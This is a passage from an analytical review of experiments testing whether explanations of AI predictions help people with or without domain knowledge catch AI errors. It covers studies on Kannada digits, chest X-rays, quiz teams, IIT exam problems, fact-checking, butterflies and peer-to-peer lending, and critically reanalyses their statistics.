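The accuracy of the model and of the people also affects how much improvement is possible. Someone who already catches 90% of the errors on a task can gain at most 10 points. Even when both tasks leave room for improvement, the comparison depends on the scale. Raising error detection from 10% to 20% and from 50% to 60% are equal gains in percentage points. In terms of d′, if people accept right predictions at the same rate as before, the first is a gain of 0.44 and the second a gain of 0.25. So G(k) and G(u) could be equal on one scale and unequal on another when the tasks have different starting points.

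The tasks may also differ in how their explanations are displayed. A reader is more likely to miss a bad line among twelve than among four. If the unfamiliar task also has more inputs, or inputs with longer names and stranger units, the explanation may fail because of its length. A forester would have trouble with this too, though probably less.

Moral objections could matter a great deal when people judge predictions about reoffending, but hardly at all when they judge predictions about trees based on features such as elevation. People may reject a prediction about reoffending because it relies on a defendant's race or sex, or because they dislike labelling a young person a future criminal. They may be right to object, but the objection helps them catch errors only if the model is wrong more often in those cases.

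Comparing lists of successes and failures can also mislead for a statistical reason. With 561 participants on forest cover and 782 on reoffending, the standard error of an estimated effect is, other things being equal, about 18% larger for forest cover. If an explanation raised error detection by 6 points on reoffending (standard error 2.8) and by 5 points on forest cover (standard error 3.3), only the first result would be statistically significant by the usual convention. A reader could wrongly conclude that the explanation worked on the familiar task and failed on the unfamiliar one, although the two effects differ by only one point, with a standard error of 4.3. The weaker version of the claim is about G(k) − G(u), so testing it requires estimating that difference directly rather than counting the desired properties that an explanation has on each task.

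### Feeling informed about reoffending

The pilot study asked people which subject they had more prior knowledge of, so their answers showed only relative knowledge. A probation officer would choose reoffending, but so would someone who knows a little about crime from the news and nothing about forest ecology.

Lay people may not know reoffending well. Most have opinions about who reoffends, but few ever find out whether a particular defendant did. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that lay people predicted reoffending about as accurately as a commercial algorithm. In later tests on three other datasets, algorithms were more accurate than people, by a particularly large margin when people did not get immediate feedback on their answers.

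If many participants only felt informed, the comparison between tasks could understate the effect of real knowledge. Suppose a share p of participants really know about the familiar subject and a share r really know about the unfamiliar one. If the tasks are otherwise alike, the difference in benefit between the two tasks is

(p − r) × [G(k) − G(u)]

If real knowledge makes an explanation 20 points more useful, then with p at 80% and r at 10%, the study would find a difference of 16 − 2 = 14 points between the tasks. With p at only 30% and r still at 10%, the difference would be 6 − 2 = 4 points, which random variation could easily hide.

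But feeling informed may also affect how people use explanations. People who think they understand crime may read the reasons more carefully, question them and remember them better. Explanations would then help more on the reoffending task even if all the participants' beliefs about reoffending were false. This would fit the finding that many explanations did not improve even participants' understanding of the model on the forest cover task. A designer could then try to make an unfamiliar task more engaging without teaching anyone the subject. Separating the effect of knowledge from the effect of feeling informed requires a test of what participants know.

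### Familiar and unfamiliar digits

Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, avoided many of these difficulties by keeping the task the same and changing only the symbols. They recruited 96 native English speakers in the United States, Britain and Ireland to judge how a neural network had read handwritten digits. One block used the Arabic numerals that English speakers learn as children, and the other used the numerals of Kannada, a language spoken in the Indian state of Karnataka. Everyone completed both blocks, and the order made no difference to the results.

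For each digit, participants saw the handwritten image, the network's reading of it and a nearest-neighbour explanation made up of three similar images from the training data. They rated on five-point scales whether they agreed that the reading was correct and how helpful the explanation was. Before each block, they saw a representative image of every digit in it, with its name. They therefore knew what a Kannada 3 looks like, but they lacked a sense of how much a handwritten 3 can vary before it becomes a different number. English speakers know this about their own numerals. They can see that a 2 with a loop is still a 2, and that it differs from an 8 because the 8 has a closed upper loop.

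The two blocks were closely matched, each with 21 readings, 12 right and 9 wrong. The network was about 96% accurate on both scripts, and the two sets of images did not differ significantly on a standard measure of image similarity. Neither script is morally charged. In the table below, the acceptance rates, rejection rates and average ratings come from Ford and Keane. The other rows follow from these figures if participants accepted the wrong readings they did not reject.

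| | Arabic numerals | Kannada numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Right readings accepted | 99.7% | 90.1% |
| Wrong readings rejected (error detection) | 77% | 43% |
| Gap between acceptance rates for right and wrong readings | 77 points | 33 points |
| d′ (discrimination) | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| c (negative means a tendency to accept) | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| Average rating of right readings (1 to 5) | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Average rating of wrong readings (1 to 5) | 2.15 | 3.15 |

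The percentages seem to leave out neutral ratings. With 96 people each rating 12 correct readings, each block should have 1,152 such ratings, but the published totals are 1,144 for Arabic numerals and 1,097 for Kannada. If neutral ratings were also left out for the incorrect readings, 57% of the non-neutral ratings of misread Kannada digits were wrong.

Unfamiliarity mainly made participants worse at telling the network's right readings from its wrong ones. They were not more inclined to accept its readings of Kannada overall, and measured by c they were slightly less inclined. They still accepted right readings far more often than wrong ones, but this remaining ability could have come from the representative images, the neighbours or simply comparing shapes.

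This loss matters more in practice than the table suggests, because the experiment contained far more errors than the network normally makes. Nine of the 21 readings (43%) were wrong, whereas a network with 96% accuracy is wrong 4% of the time. Suppose people checked 1,000 ordinary readings and rejected right and wrong ones at the same rates as in the experiment. With Arabic numerals, they would reject about 31 of the 40 wrong readings and 3 of the 960 right ones, so 90% of their rejections would be justified. With Kannada numerals, they would reject 17 wrong readings and about 95 right ones, so only 15% of their rejections would be justified. People would probably become less suspicious if errors were rare, so they would reject fewer right readings but accept more wrong ones.

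Participants did not seem to notice how badly they were doing. They missed far more wrong readings in Kannada than in Arabic numerals, but spent about 15.4 seconds on wrong readings in both scripts. They also rated explanations of wrong readings no less helpful for Kannada (3.71 on average) than for Arabic numerals (3.49). Their ratings of correctness were closer to the middle of the scale for Kannada, which suggests that they felt some doubt about individual digits, but their trust in the system and satisfaction with it did not differ significantly between the blocks.

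Ford and Keane also conclude that the explanations helped people judge correct readings of Kannada digits but did not help them identify wrong ones. Their experiment cannot support either conclusion, because every participant saw an explanation with every reading. Participants detected 43% of the errors, but without a control group, nobody can tell whether they would have detected more or fewer without explanations.

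Kenny and colleagues had earlier tested the same kind of explanation on Arabic numerals, in a series of experiments from 2021 that Ford and Keane summarise. Some participants saw explanations and others saw none. People who saw explanations rated the network's wrong readings as *less* incorrect, though they still recognised them as errors. Explanations did not affect ratings of right readings. Although the participants had known these numerals since childhood, the explanations gave them no advantage in judging mistakes. On this evidence, G(k) for nearest-neighbour explanations of digits is at best close to zero.

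One likely reason is how the network makes mistakes. If it misreads a looped 2 as an 8, that is probably because the image resembles some of the 8s in its training data. The nearest neighbours may then be 8s with similar loops, which make the mistake look understandable. Unlike the three similar houses whose prices conflicted with the model's prediction, these neighbours seem to confirm the network's prediction.

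The theory of partial knowledge suggests another reason: explanations should help least when people know a task very well or hardly at all. English speakers need almost no help to read Arabic numerals and know almost nothing about Kannada ones, so the two tasks are close to these extremes. Testing people partway through a Kannada course would have been more informative than either task.

### Mushrooms and other comparisons

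*Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* compared three kinds of explanation in an experiment where 501 people made decisions about picking mushrooms with advice from an image classifier. The explanations were coloured maps of the image regions that influenced the classification, nearest-neighbour examples, and visual concepts that parts of the network respond to. Nearest-neighbour examples improved the correctness of people's decisions the most.

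Identifying mushrooms is probably an unfamiliar task for most people, so this looks like evidence against the stronger version of the claim. It is not conclusive, because people who pick mushrooms may have known more than most, and people can make more correct decisions without getting better at detecting errors. But a plausible mechanism is that comparing photographs mostly takes eyesight, and a labelled photograph of a similar mushroom may give the viewer new information about mushrooms.

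The effects also varied from one mushroom to another. Explanations seemed to work best when they gave people reason to doubt a wrong classification or trust a right one. This may explain why the results for mushrooms and digits differed. A beginner would suspect an error if the neighbours looked unlike the mushroom, but neighbours that look just like a misread digit would reassure even someone who can read it. An explanation's usefulness would then depend on what it reveals about the particular error, as well as on what the reader knows.

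Some studies that cover several subjects do not measure errors. *explanation form* describes interviews and card sorting with 32 lay people about four tasks, including a reasonably familiar one, estimating the price of a house, and a less familiar one, using a bird recognition tool to prepare for a biology exam. In the interviews, participants gave their views on the advantages and drawbacks of different explanations. The helpfulness ratings for Kannada digits suggest that people can like an explanation that doesn't help them detect errors.

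Wang and Yin's experiments have a control group but tasks that differ in many ways, while Ford and Keane's has closely matched tasks but no control group. Adding a control group to the digit experiment would show how explanations affect people who cannot read Kannada. But the 34-point difference in error detection might still arise because the nine misread Kannada digits are harder to recognise than the nine Arabic ones. Overall similarity between images does not rule this out, because a small stroke can separate one numeral from another. Testing readers of Kannada could. If they also caught only about 43% of the errors, the images would explain the difference. Catching most of them would instead point to people's knowledge as the cause, and the experimenters could then compare readers and non-readers of Kannada on the same digits, with and without explanations.

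## Comparisons between people, and between questions, on the same task

Comparing people on a single task, such as readers and non-readers of Kannada on the same digits, removes the differences between tasks. If researchers also randomly assign who sees explanations, they can estimate G(k) in people who know the subject and G(u) in people who don't, and subtract one from the other. Few experiments have both the four groups this requires (informed and uninformed people, each with and without explanations) and some wrong predictions for them to catch.

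### Experts and non-experts

In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison and colleagues (2024) asked 136 people with different levels of expertise to identify bird species with help from an AI whose explanations were sometimes wrong. Both the wrong explanations and people's expertise affected how much participants relied on the AI and how well they did with it.

A wrong explanation can lead knowledgeable people to reject a correct prediction. If the AI names a bird's species correctly but cites a wing bar that the bird does not have, an experienced birdwatcher may reject the right answer, while a beginner who misses the error accepts it. Expertise can therefore increase both error detection and underreliance.

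The contrast in knowledge is easier to define among physicians. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, studied 222 physicians, who were either radiologists or specialists in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician reviewed eight chest X-rays, each with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis. Some suggestions were explained by an annotation marking where the X-ray showed the suggested condition. The researchers also varied whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI or an experienced radiologist.

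They had to leave two of the eight cases out of the analysis. A technical fault hid the annotations in one. The other was a normal X-ray, which had nothing to annotate. Similarly, an AI that predicts a network can't be coloured with three colours has no colouring to show.

In the remaining six cases, annotations raised the accuracy of the non-radiologists by 5.66% (p = 0.042) and that of the radiologists by 3.41% (p = 0.120). Gaube and colleagues conclude that the non-radiologists benefited considerably. These results do not show that annotations helped non-radiologists more than radiologists, even though only the non-radiologists' gain is statistically significant. The p values imply standard errors of about 2.8 and 2.2 points for the two gains. The gains differ by 2.25 points, with a standard error of about 3.5. The paper's regression has no term for whether the effect of annotations depends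 on expertise.

Even a real difference of this size might only reflect how close the radiologists already were to a perfect score. The regression assumes that annotations multiply everybody's odds of a correct diagnosis (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by the same factor, which it puts at 2.30 for advice with a human label. For a typical case and an otherwise average physician at the start of their career, its estimates imply these rates of correct diagnosis:

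| | Without annotation | With annotation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-radiologists | 85.4% | 93.1% | 7.7 points |
| Radiologists | 92.8% | 96.7% | 3.9 points |

An effect that is identical for both groups in terms of odds gives the non-radiologists twice the gain in percentage points.

The estimates also suggest a smaller benefit when the advice was labeled as coming from AI. The factor is then 2.30 × 0.57, or 1.31, and the gain for a non-radiologist falls to less than two points. The difference between the labels was not statistically significant, but the smaller estimate makes the result weaker evidence about explanations of AI advice than the overall effect of annotations suggests.

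On the one X-ray that was much harder than the others, the annotations seem to have helped even the radiologists a good deal. The theory of partial knowledge would predict this, since experts should gain most where their own knowledge is not enough. But this is only one case, and the researchers did not plan the comparison around it.

The experiment cannot test error detection, because every suggested diagnosis was correct. A physician who copied each suggestion without looking at the X-ray would have scored 100%. Annotations may have helped people see the abnormality or just made the advice more persuasive, and either effect would raise accuracy when the advice is correct. Distinguishing these effects would require wrong advice, because people would detect fewer errors if annotations only made the advice more persuasive.

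*Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* reports a smaller experiment that used a model's predictions for real lung cancer patients. Ten lung cancer specialists and ten other physicians each judged ten cases, first alone and then with the model's prediction and its feature contributions. One task was to predict whether the disease would come under control. Their sensitivity, the share of actual positives they identified, rose from 0.68 to 0.83 among the specialists and from 0.77 to 0.90 among the others. The gains were 15 and 13 points, so knowledge of lung cancer made little visible difference to the size of the gain.

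But the physicians received the predictions and explanations together, so the explanations may not have contributed to these gains. Part of the improvement also came from the physicians being more willing to answer yes. Specificity, the share of actual negatives they identified, fell slightly, while overall accuracy rose from 0.57 to 0.65.

### More and less skilled quiz players

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 people who were all good at the task, but not equally good. Their experience in competitive quizzes ranged from one year to more than seven. They formed nine teams and played 24 games. In one phase of each game, a team agreed on an answer, saw two AI systems' answers with confidence scores and written explanations, and then gave a final answer.

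One question was which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The team answered nitrogen on its own. One AI used the right method but got the arithmetic wrong and answered carbon, with 93% confidence. The other answered nitrogen, with 87% confidence, and the team kept its answer. To find the mistake in the first AI's explanation, a player needs to know the atomic numbers of boron (5) and fluorine (9) and work out that the midpoint is 7.

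Overall, the teams achieved complementary performance. They were right 42.8% of the time on their own and 81.7% with the AI systems, while an AI picked at random was right 59.4% of the time. Someone who always knew which of the two AI systems to believe would have scored 77.6%. Gor and colleagues had commissioned questions on which people and AI systems have different strengths, which makes complementary performance more likely.

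Gor and colleagues report inconsistent findings on skill. In an appendix, they describe high-skill players as better calibrated than low-skill players, with a gap of 8% compared with 22%. But across the nine teams, they found no relation between how well a team answered questions and how well it used the AI. Middling teams had the best balance, while a strong team rejected too much correct advice and a weak team accepted too much incorrect advice. They also suggest that skilled teams are especially prone to stick with a wrong answer when one AI agrees with it, because expertise makes them overconfident. Nine teams are too few to tell which of these accounts is right.

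The reported overreliance rate of 1.7% covers only the 666 cases in which the team had the right answer to begin with, and amounts to about 11 switches to a wrong one. In half of all cases, the team had no answer or was unsure of it. Teams then adopted an AI answer 96.3% of the time, although the AI was right in only 73.4% of these cases. If overreliance means accepting any wrong prediction, it was far more common than 1.7%, and it happened mostly when the players didn't know enough to be sure of an answer.

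Players also seem to have used their knowledge to check the answers more than the reasons. One of the researchers, an experienced quiz player, watched recordings of the games and noted why teams revised their answers. Leaving aside decisions settled by the two AI systems agreeing, teams relied on their own knowledge in 75.2% of 307 decisions and on an explanation in 9.8%, or about 30. They ended up right in 90.9% of the decisions based on their own knowledge and 83.3% of those based on an explanation. Both figures overstate accuracy because the analysis leaves out cases where neither the team's first answer nor either AI was right. Still, the pattern fits the redundancy objection, since a player who recognises the right answer has little need for the argument behind it.

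When players did choose between explanations, the features that predicted their choice were mostly poor predictors of a correct answer. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of each explanation, some with the help of a language model. The best single predictor of a correct answer was whether the explanation showed an understanding of the question, with 76% accuracy, while the best predictor of the players' choice was whether it contained quotation marks, with 70%. Only the use of specific clues from the question as evidence ranked high as a predictor of both.

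When the two AIs disagreed, the teams' rate of picking the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. They are very unlikely to have learned enough history and chemistry in one day to explain this, so it is more likely that they got to know the AI systems. Studies of experts and beginners rarely separate that kind of knowledge from knowledge of the subject. Every game also included explanations, so the study did not test whether explanations improved anyone's error detection.

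### Exam problems with right and wrong answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high-school graduates to judge a language model's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. They assigned explanations at random. Each person saw eight problems, four with right answers and four with wrong ones, and earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly. Four of the problems were the same for everyone.

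The researchers wanted people with what the theory calls partial knowledge, enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problem. They argue that people who could solve it would not need the explanation, while people with no background would find every explanation equally opaque.

Each of the five conditions had 25 participants. One group saw only the model's answer. Another also saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it generated before answering, and a third saw a short summary of that trace. The fourth group saw a one-sided explanation, which a second model wrote afterwards to argue that the answer was correct. The last group saw a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against the answer.

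Since half the answers were wrong, people who accepted everything would have judged 50% correctly, and so would people who rejected everything. With H for the share of right answers accepted and F for the share of wrong ones,

accuracy = 50% + (H − F)/2

so accuracy here measures discrimination, which it does not do in most experiments. The values of d′ below follow from the published acceptance rates.

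| Condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | d′ | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 0.16 | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 43.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 0.39 | 43.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 0.57 | 41.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 | 40.9% |

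Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In their experiment, it was highest in the group that saw no explanation. Their figures therefore do not support their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and significantly increased false trust compared with seeing the answer alone. They attribute the no-explanation group's result to its limited knowledge of the subject, but everyone else in the experiment had the same limits.

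The acceptance rates also don't support the researchers' conclusion about traces. People accepted 54.2% of wrong answers without an explanation and 54.0% with the trace, while their acceptance of right answers rose from 60.4% to 75.0%. If the trace had merely been persuasive, both rates should have risen. People distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well with the trace as with the two-sided explanation, which the researchers single out as the only one that genuinely improved this ability. The main difference is that people who saw the trace accepted more answers, both right and wrong, than people who saw the two-sided explanation.

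The worry about persuasion has more support for one-sided explanations. People who saw them accepted 58.0% of wrong answers, while people who saw both sides accepted 46.9%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.017). But the rate for one-sided explanations was only 3.8 points higher than the rate for the answer alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

All the significance tests in the appendix compare other conditions with the two-sided explanation, so none of them tests whether the trace had any effect compared with the answer alone. There is weak evidence that two-sided explanations improved accuracy over the answer alone. The difference was significant in a model that allows for differences between participants and between problems (p = 0.032), but a simpler comparison gives a gain of 7.3 points with a 95% interval from −2.6 to 17.0.

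### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

Before seeing the AI's answer to a problem, participants said whether they knew the answer immediately, might be able to solve the problem given more time, or could not solve it. Their responses allow comparisons between questions as well as between people, because the same person could know the answer to one question and be unable to solve another.

Palod and colleagues report accuracy for each level of familiarity but not the number of judgements behind it. The counts in brackets here are calculated from the published percentages.

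| Condition | Knew the answer | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% (28 of 35) | 47.4% (46 of 97) | 46.7% (28 of 60) |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% (10 of 13) | 61.0% (64 of 105) | 51.2% (42 of 82) |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% (19 of 24) | 51.8% (43 of 83) | 57.0% (53 of 93) |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% (7 of 11) | 61.7% (58 of 94) | 58.9% (56 of 95) |
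| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% (8 of 13) | 64.0% (57 of 89) | 56.7% (51 of 90) |

At first sight, the results count against both versions of the claim about domain knowledge. With the reasoning trace, accuracy was 16 points lower among people who knew the answer and 12 points higher among people who could not solve the problem. Knowledge should have made the trace more useful, but it seems to have made it harmful. None of the four explanations improved accuracy among those who knew the answer, while all four improved it in the other two groups.

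The numbers in brackets greatly weaken the first half of this result. The 63.6% is 7 correct judgements out of 11, and one more would have made it 72.7%. The drop of 16 points has a standard error of about 16, and the gain of 12 points among people who could not solve the problem has a standard error of about 8. These standard errors are probably too small, because they treat every judgement as independent although each participant supplied several. The appendix contains no tests by familiarity.

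The people who claimed to know the answer are not quite comparable across conditions, either. They account for 18% of judgements in the group that saw only the answer and 5.5% in the group that saw the trace. Random assignment should have made these shares similar. A few confident participants may have landed in one group by chance. Reading a long trace for one problem may also have made people less willing to claim they knew the answer to the next.

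Not everyone who claimed to know the answer knew it. In the group without explanations, participants who made this claim accepted 7 of 18 wrong answers, which someone who knew the right answer would have had no reason to do. Participants had typed in their own answers first, so the researchers could have separated those who knew the answer from those who only thought they did, but the published results do not make this distinction.

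The same arithmetic yields error detection for each group, which the paper does not report:

| Condition | Knew the answer | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% (11 of 18) | 45% (21 of 47) | 39% (12 of 31) |
| One-sided explanation | 57% (4 of 7) | 47% (22 of 47) | 35% (16 of 46) |
| Summary of the trace | 73% (8 of 11) | 42% (16 of 38) | 49% (25 of 51) |
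| Reasoning trace | 25% (1 of 4) | 45% (21 of 47) | 49% (24 of 49) |
| Two-sided explanation | 60% (3 of 5) | 67% (30 of 45) | 39% (18 of 46) |

The column for people who knew the answer covers only 45 wrong answers across all five conditions, too few to support any conclusion. In the other two columns, the results for two-sided explanations and for traces point in opposite directions.

Two-sided explanations raised error detection by 22 points among people who thought they might solve the problem, but made no difference among people who could not, as the weaker version of the claim predicts. When people who knew the answer are included, the effect is largest in the middle group, which also fits the theory of partial knowledge. Reasoning traces did not improve error detection among people who might have solved the problem, but raised it by about 10 points among people who could not.

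Neither pattern is well established. The 22-point gain has a standard error of about 10 and is the largest of the eight differences from the answer-only condition in those two columns. The claim depends on the difference between a 22-point gain in one group and no gain in the other, which has a standard error of about 15.

An example from the paper suggests how a two-sided explanation might depend on what the reader knows. The problem was to find the value of

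∫ x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) dx, from −π/2 to π/2

and the AI correctly chose π²/4 − 2 from four options. The arguments in favour described a standard method. Replacing x by −x and adding the two versions of the integral removes the awkward denominator, which leaves an integral that students learn to do by parts. The arguments against listed slips that somebody might make along the way, such as getting a sign wrong or forgetting to halve the result. None of them identified a slip that the AI *had* made. A reader with some calculus can go through the list and check each step, while a reader without it sees one confident paragraph on each side.

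Partial knowledge can also make the explanation unnecessary. On this interval, x² cos x never exceeds about 0.55 and the denominator is always greater than 1, so the integral is less than 0.55π, or about 1.7. The AI's answer is about 0.47, and the other three options are above 4. A student who could not evaluate the integral could still confirm the answer this way. The experiment was meant to leave people unable to verify answers themselves, but it may not have done so for a problem like this one.

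A trace might help someone who cannot solve the problem if it contains signs of trouble that people can read without knowing the subject, such as hesitation and changes of direction. These signs are unreliable, since the trace for the integral contains several doubts about a step that turns out to be right. Participants' ratings give a rough idea of how useful such impressions are. People who saw the trace found it unhelpful for 49 of 100 wrong answers and 38 of 100 right ones. If they had rejected the answers with an unhelpful trace and accepted the rest, 55.5% of their judgements would have been correct, slightly more than the 50% expected from guessing.

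Even that may be an overstatement, because participants rated each trace after they had judged the answer. Some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong.

The results for people who could not solve the problem are some evidence against the stronger version of the claim, that explanations are useless without knowledge. But a high-school graduate who cannot solve a competitive exam problem may still know a fair amount of chemistry. Palod and colleagues deliberately avoided people with no background, so even their least informed group knew far more than the alien that Chen, Feng and colleagues imagine.

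### Familiar and unfamiliar claims

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* bases its finding that familiarity with a claim made no difference on a fact-checking experiment, which also appeared separately in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026). The 208 participants each assessed an AI's verdicts on eight claims from professional fact-checking sites such as Snopes and Full Fact. Depending on their group, they saw an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain, or just the verdict and a certainty score. Everyone could also open the two documents the AI had used to reach its verdict.

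Those documents may be why familiarity did not matter. Participants who had never heard of a claim could read about it in the evidence, so the experiment supplied much of the knowledge that they would otherwise have lacked. Participants overwhelmingly named the evidence as their most useful source of information, whether or not they had an explanation and whether or not the AI was right. In a trial run, Warren and colleagues had also noticed that people often became absorbed in the documents and ignored the AI.

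They therefore changed the task. The trial version had asked participants whether each claim was true. In the new version, participants had five minutes for each claim and chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. Someone who distrusts the AI's verdict can now reject it without knowing the right one, but this also makes rejection easy, which may inflate error detection.

The researchers removed source names from the documents, and many participants tried to guess how reliable the sources were. Background knowledge might have mattered more if the names had been visible. Someone who follows medical news would know which of two health websites to believe, even if the claim was new to them. A null result for familiarity with claims therefore does not show whether broader knowledge of a subject would have helped.

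### What else comes with knowledge

People in all of these studies already had or lacked expertise, so experts and non-experts may also differ in other ways. The radiologists in the X-ray experiment rated their knowledge of AI more highly than the other physicians did, and physicians who rated it highly made more accurate diagnoses. Gaube and colleagues adjusted for these ratings, but a rating on a short scale is a crude measure of what people know about AI. Radiologists also look at images all day at work, so if they need annotations less than emergency physicians do, the reason may be practice in spotting abnormalities rather than a better understanding of what abnormalities mean.

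This kind of problem can distort the comparison in either direction. If people with strong reasoning skills are more likely to study a subject and are also better at finding flaws in an explanation, G(k) would be larger than G(u) even if knowledge of the subject contributed nothing. G(k) would be too small if people who know a subject tend to trust their first answer and skip the explanation, as Gor and colleagues suspect skilled teams do. The study could then fail to detect that knowledge helps anyone willing to use it.

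Comparing a person's answers to familiar and unfamiliar questions avoids differences between people, but the questions themselves differ. The problems that people claim to know are probably easier, and the explanations for them may be shorter or have more obvious errors. On the four exam problems that everyone saw, researchers could avoid differences between questions by comparing people who knew the answer to a given problem with people who did not, but this would reintroduce differences between people.

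Whether this matters depends on the decision. A hospital deciding which of its physicians should see annotations only needs to know who benefits from them, and it can learn that by comparing existing specialists. If the hospital is deciding whether to train its emergency physicians in radiology before giving them the software, it needs to know whether the training would help them catch errors. Finding that out requires teaching radiology to some people, chosen at random, and not to others.

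## Experiments that teach or withhold knowledge

Teaching a subject to randomly chosen participants should even out the other differences between people who know it and people who don't. Studies of the knowledge participants already have, such as the one by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), cannot do this. The subject must be something people can learn in a few minutes, so these experiments cannot use radiology.

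### Lessons about butterflies

Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, compared 22 computer science students with 22 doctors on three tasks. One was to tell male monarch butterflies, which have thin veins and black spots on their hindwings, from females, which have thick veins and no spots. The researchers taught these differences to the students but not to the doctors. Another was to tell monarchs from viceroys, which have a horizontal line across each hindwing, and the researchers taught this to both groups. The third was to tell pneumonia from a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray. They taught this to neither group, so only the doctors had the relevant knowledge.

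Each task had four images. For each image, participants classified it themselves, saw an explanation of a model's prediction, and then rated the model from 2 (recommend) to −2 (reject). The models were imaginary. Participants were told that each image involved a different model and that every model was 97% accurate.

The explanations varied in alignment and faithfulness. *Alignment* is whether an explanation agrees with domain knowledge. For example, highlighting the spots on a male monarch's hindwings is aligned, while highlighting a leaf behind the butterfly is not. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects the model, and participants saw it as an F-score between 0 and 1. The explanation serves as a simple model that imitates the real one, and the score is the share of slightly altered versions of the image on which the two produce the same or similar output. Han and colleagues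 used only extreme scores, such as 0.05 and 0.95, and each task had one image for every combination of high or low faithfulness with good or bad alignment.

The table shows how many points each property added to the average rating.

| Task and group | Alignment, when F-score was high / low | Faithfulness, when highlights were aligned / unaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Butterfly sexes, students (taught) | 1.50 / 1.05 | 0.50 / 0.05 |
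| Butterfly sexes, doctors (not taught) | −0.10 / 0.25 | 0.45 / 0.80 |
| X-rays, doctors (medical training) | 1.81 / 1.11 | 0.82 / 0.11 |
| X-rays, students (no training) | 0.23 / 0.00 | 0.32 / 0.09 |

Alignment had a strong effect on people who knew the subject and almost none on people who didn't. On the species task, which both groups had learned, alignment added between 0.95 and 1.63 points in each group.

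Han and colleagues did not assign the lesson at random, since they taught every student and no doctor. The difference on butterfly sexes alone could mean that computer science students look at highlighted images more carefully than doctors do. But on the X-rays, the students ignored alignment while the doctors paid attention to it. A lasting difference between the groups would not reverse between tasks, so knowledge is the more likely cause.

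The other half of the paper's conclusion, that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, has less support. Only one of the four lay comparisons for faithfulness was statistically significant, the 0.80 difference among doctors judging butterflies. (The threshold was 0.05 divided by 36 tests, or about 0.0014, which the paper misprints as 0.0001.) Students judging X-rays barely responded to either property, although one wrote of using the F-score because "I didn't know whether what it highlighted was correct". Doctors judging X-rays raised their rating of an aligned explanation by 0.82 points when its F-score was high, more than the students did.

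Two details of the analysis are also puzzling. Han and colleagues say they kept only laypeople who misclassified all four images, yet the published averages fit a sample of 20 doctors for butterfly sexes and all 22 students for X-rays. Someone guessing between two options would get all four wrong only one time in 16, so the filter was probably looser than described. The appendix also reports the same two test statistics for doctors judging X-rays as for one group judging butterfly species, although the average effects differ, so one pair may be a copying error. Neither problem is likely to explain a pattern as large as the one for alignment.

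The experiment measured trust in a model, not error detection, because participants never accepted or rejected a prediction. A model that is 97% accurate makes about 30 errors in 1,000 predictions. Suppose a knowledgeable person finds the cited reason suspicious for 40% of wrong predictions and 10% of right ones, as in the earlier hypothetical example. That person would suspect 12 of the 30 wrong predictions and 97 of the 970 right ones, so only 11% of the suspicions would be justified. The lesson gave people an opinion about the reasons, but the experiment did not test whether acting on that opinion would have helped.

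Han and colleagues call the experts' reliance on alignment a cognitive bias. That is fair when experts are deciding whether to recommend a model, since a highlight with an F-score of 0.05 reveals almost nothing about how the model works, but less fair when they are checking a single prediction. A student who knows about the spots can look at the highlighted area and check the butterfly's sex, even if the model never used that part of the image. As Fok and Weld argue, an explanation need not be faithful to help someone verify an answer. The doctors who went by the F-score were using the poorer guide for checking a prediction, because an explanation can be perfectly faithful even when the model's reasons are bad.

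### Expert knowledge for amateur lenders

In peer-to-peer lending, people lend money to strangers through a website and choose which loans to fund. In *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI*, Dikmen and Burns (2022) had non-experts make such investments in a simulator with the help of an AI assistant. Some participants also had access to domain knowledge that expert decision-makers had identified, and they relied less on the assistant when it was wrong.

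This experiment is closer to a test of error detection than the butterfly experiment was, because the assistant made mistakes and the researchers recorded how participants responded. It is unclear whether access to domain knowledge improved performance. Participants who had it trusted the assistant less, but their investments did no better overall. *A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Dikmen, 2022), a thesis that appears to describe the same experiment, instead reports better task performance and only a limited effect on people's perceptions of the AI.

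The sample may be too small to settle which description is better. The thesis reports 60 participants in three conditions: knowledge on a separate display, knowledge embedded in the assistant, and no access to it. If the groups were equal, comparing the 40 people who had the knowledge with the 20 who didn't would reliably detect only large effects. A difference would have to exceed half a standard deviation to reach significance, so one reasonable measure of performance could easily show a significant difference while another didn't.

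People may also catch more errors without earning more. Like Fok and Weld's imaginary image labellers, a beginner who rejects a bad recommendation may replace it with another bad choice. Investors who trust the assistant less may turn down some of its good recommendations.

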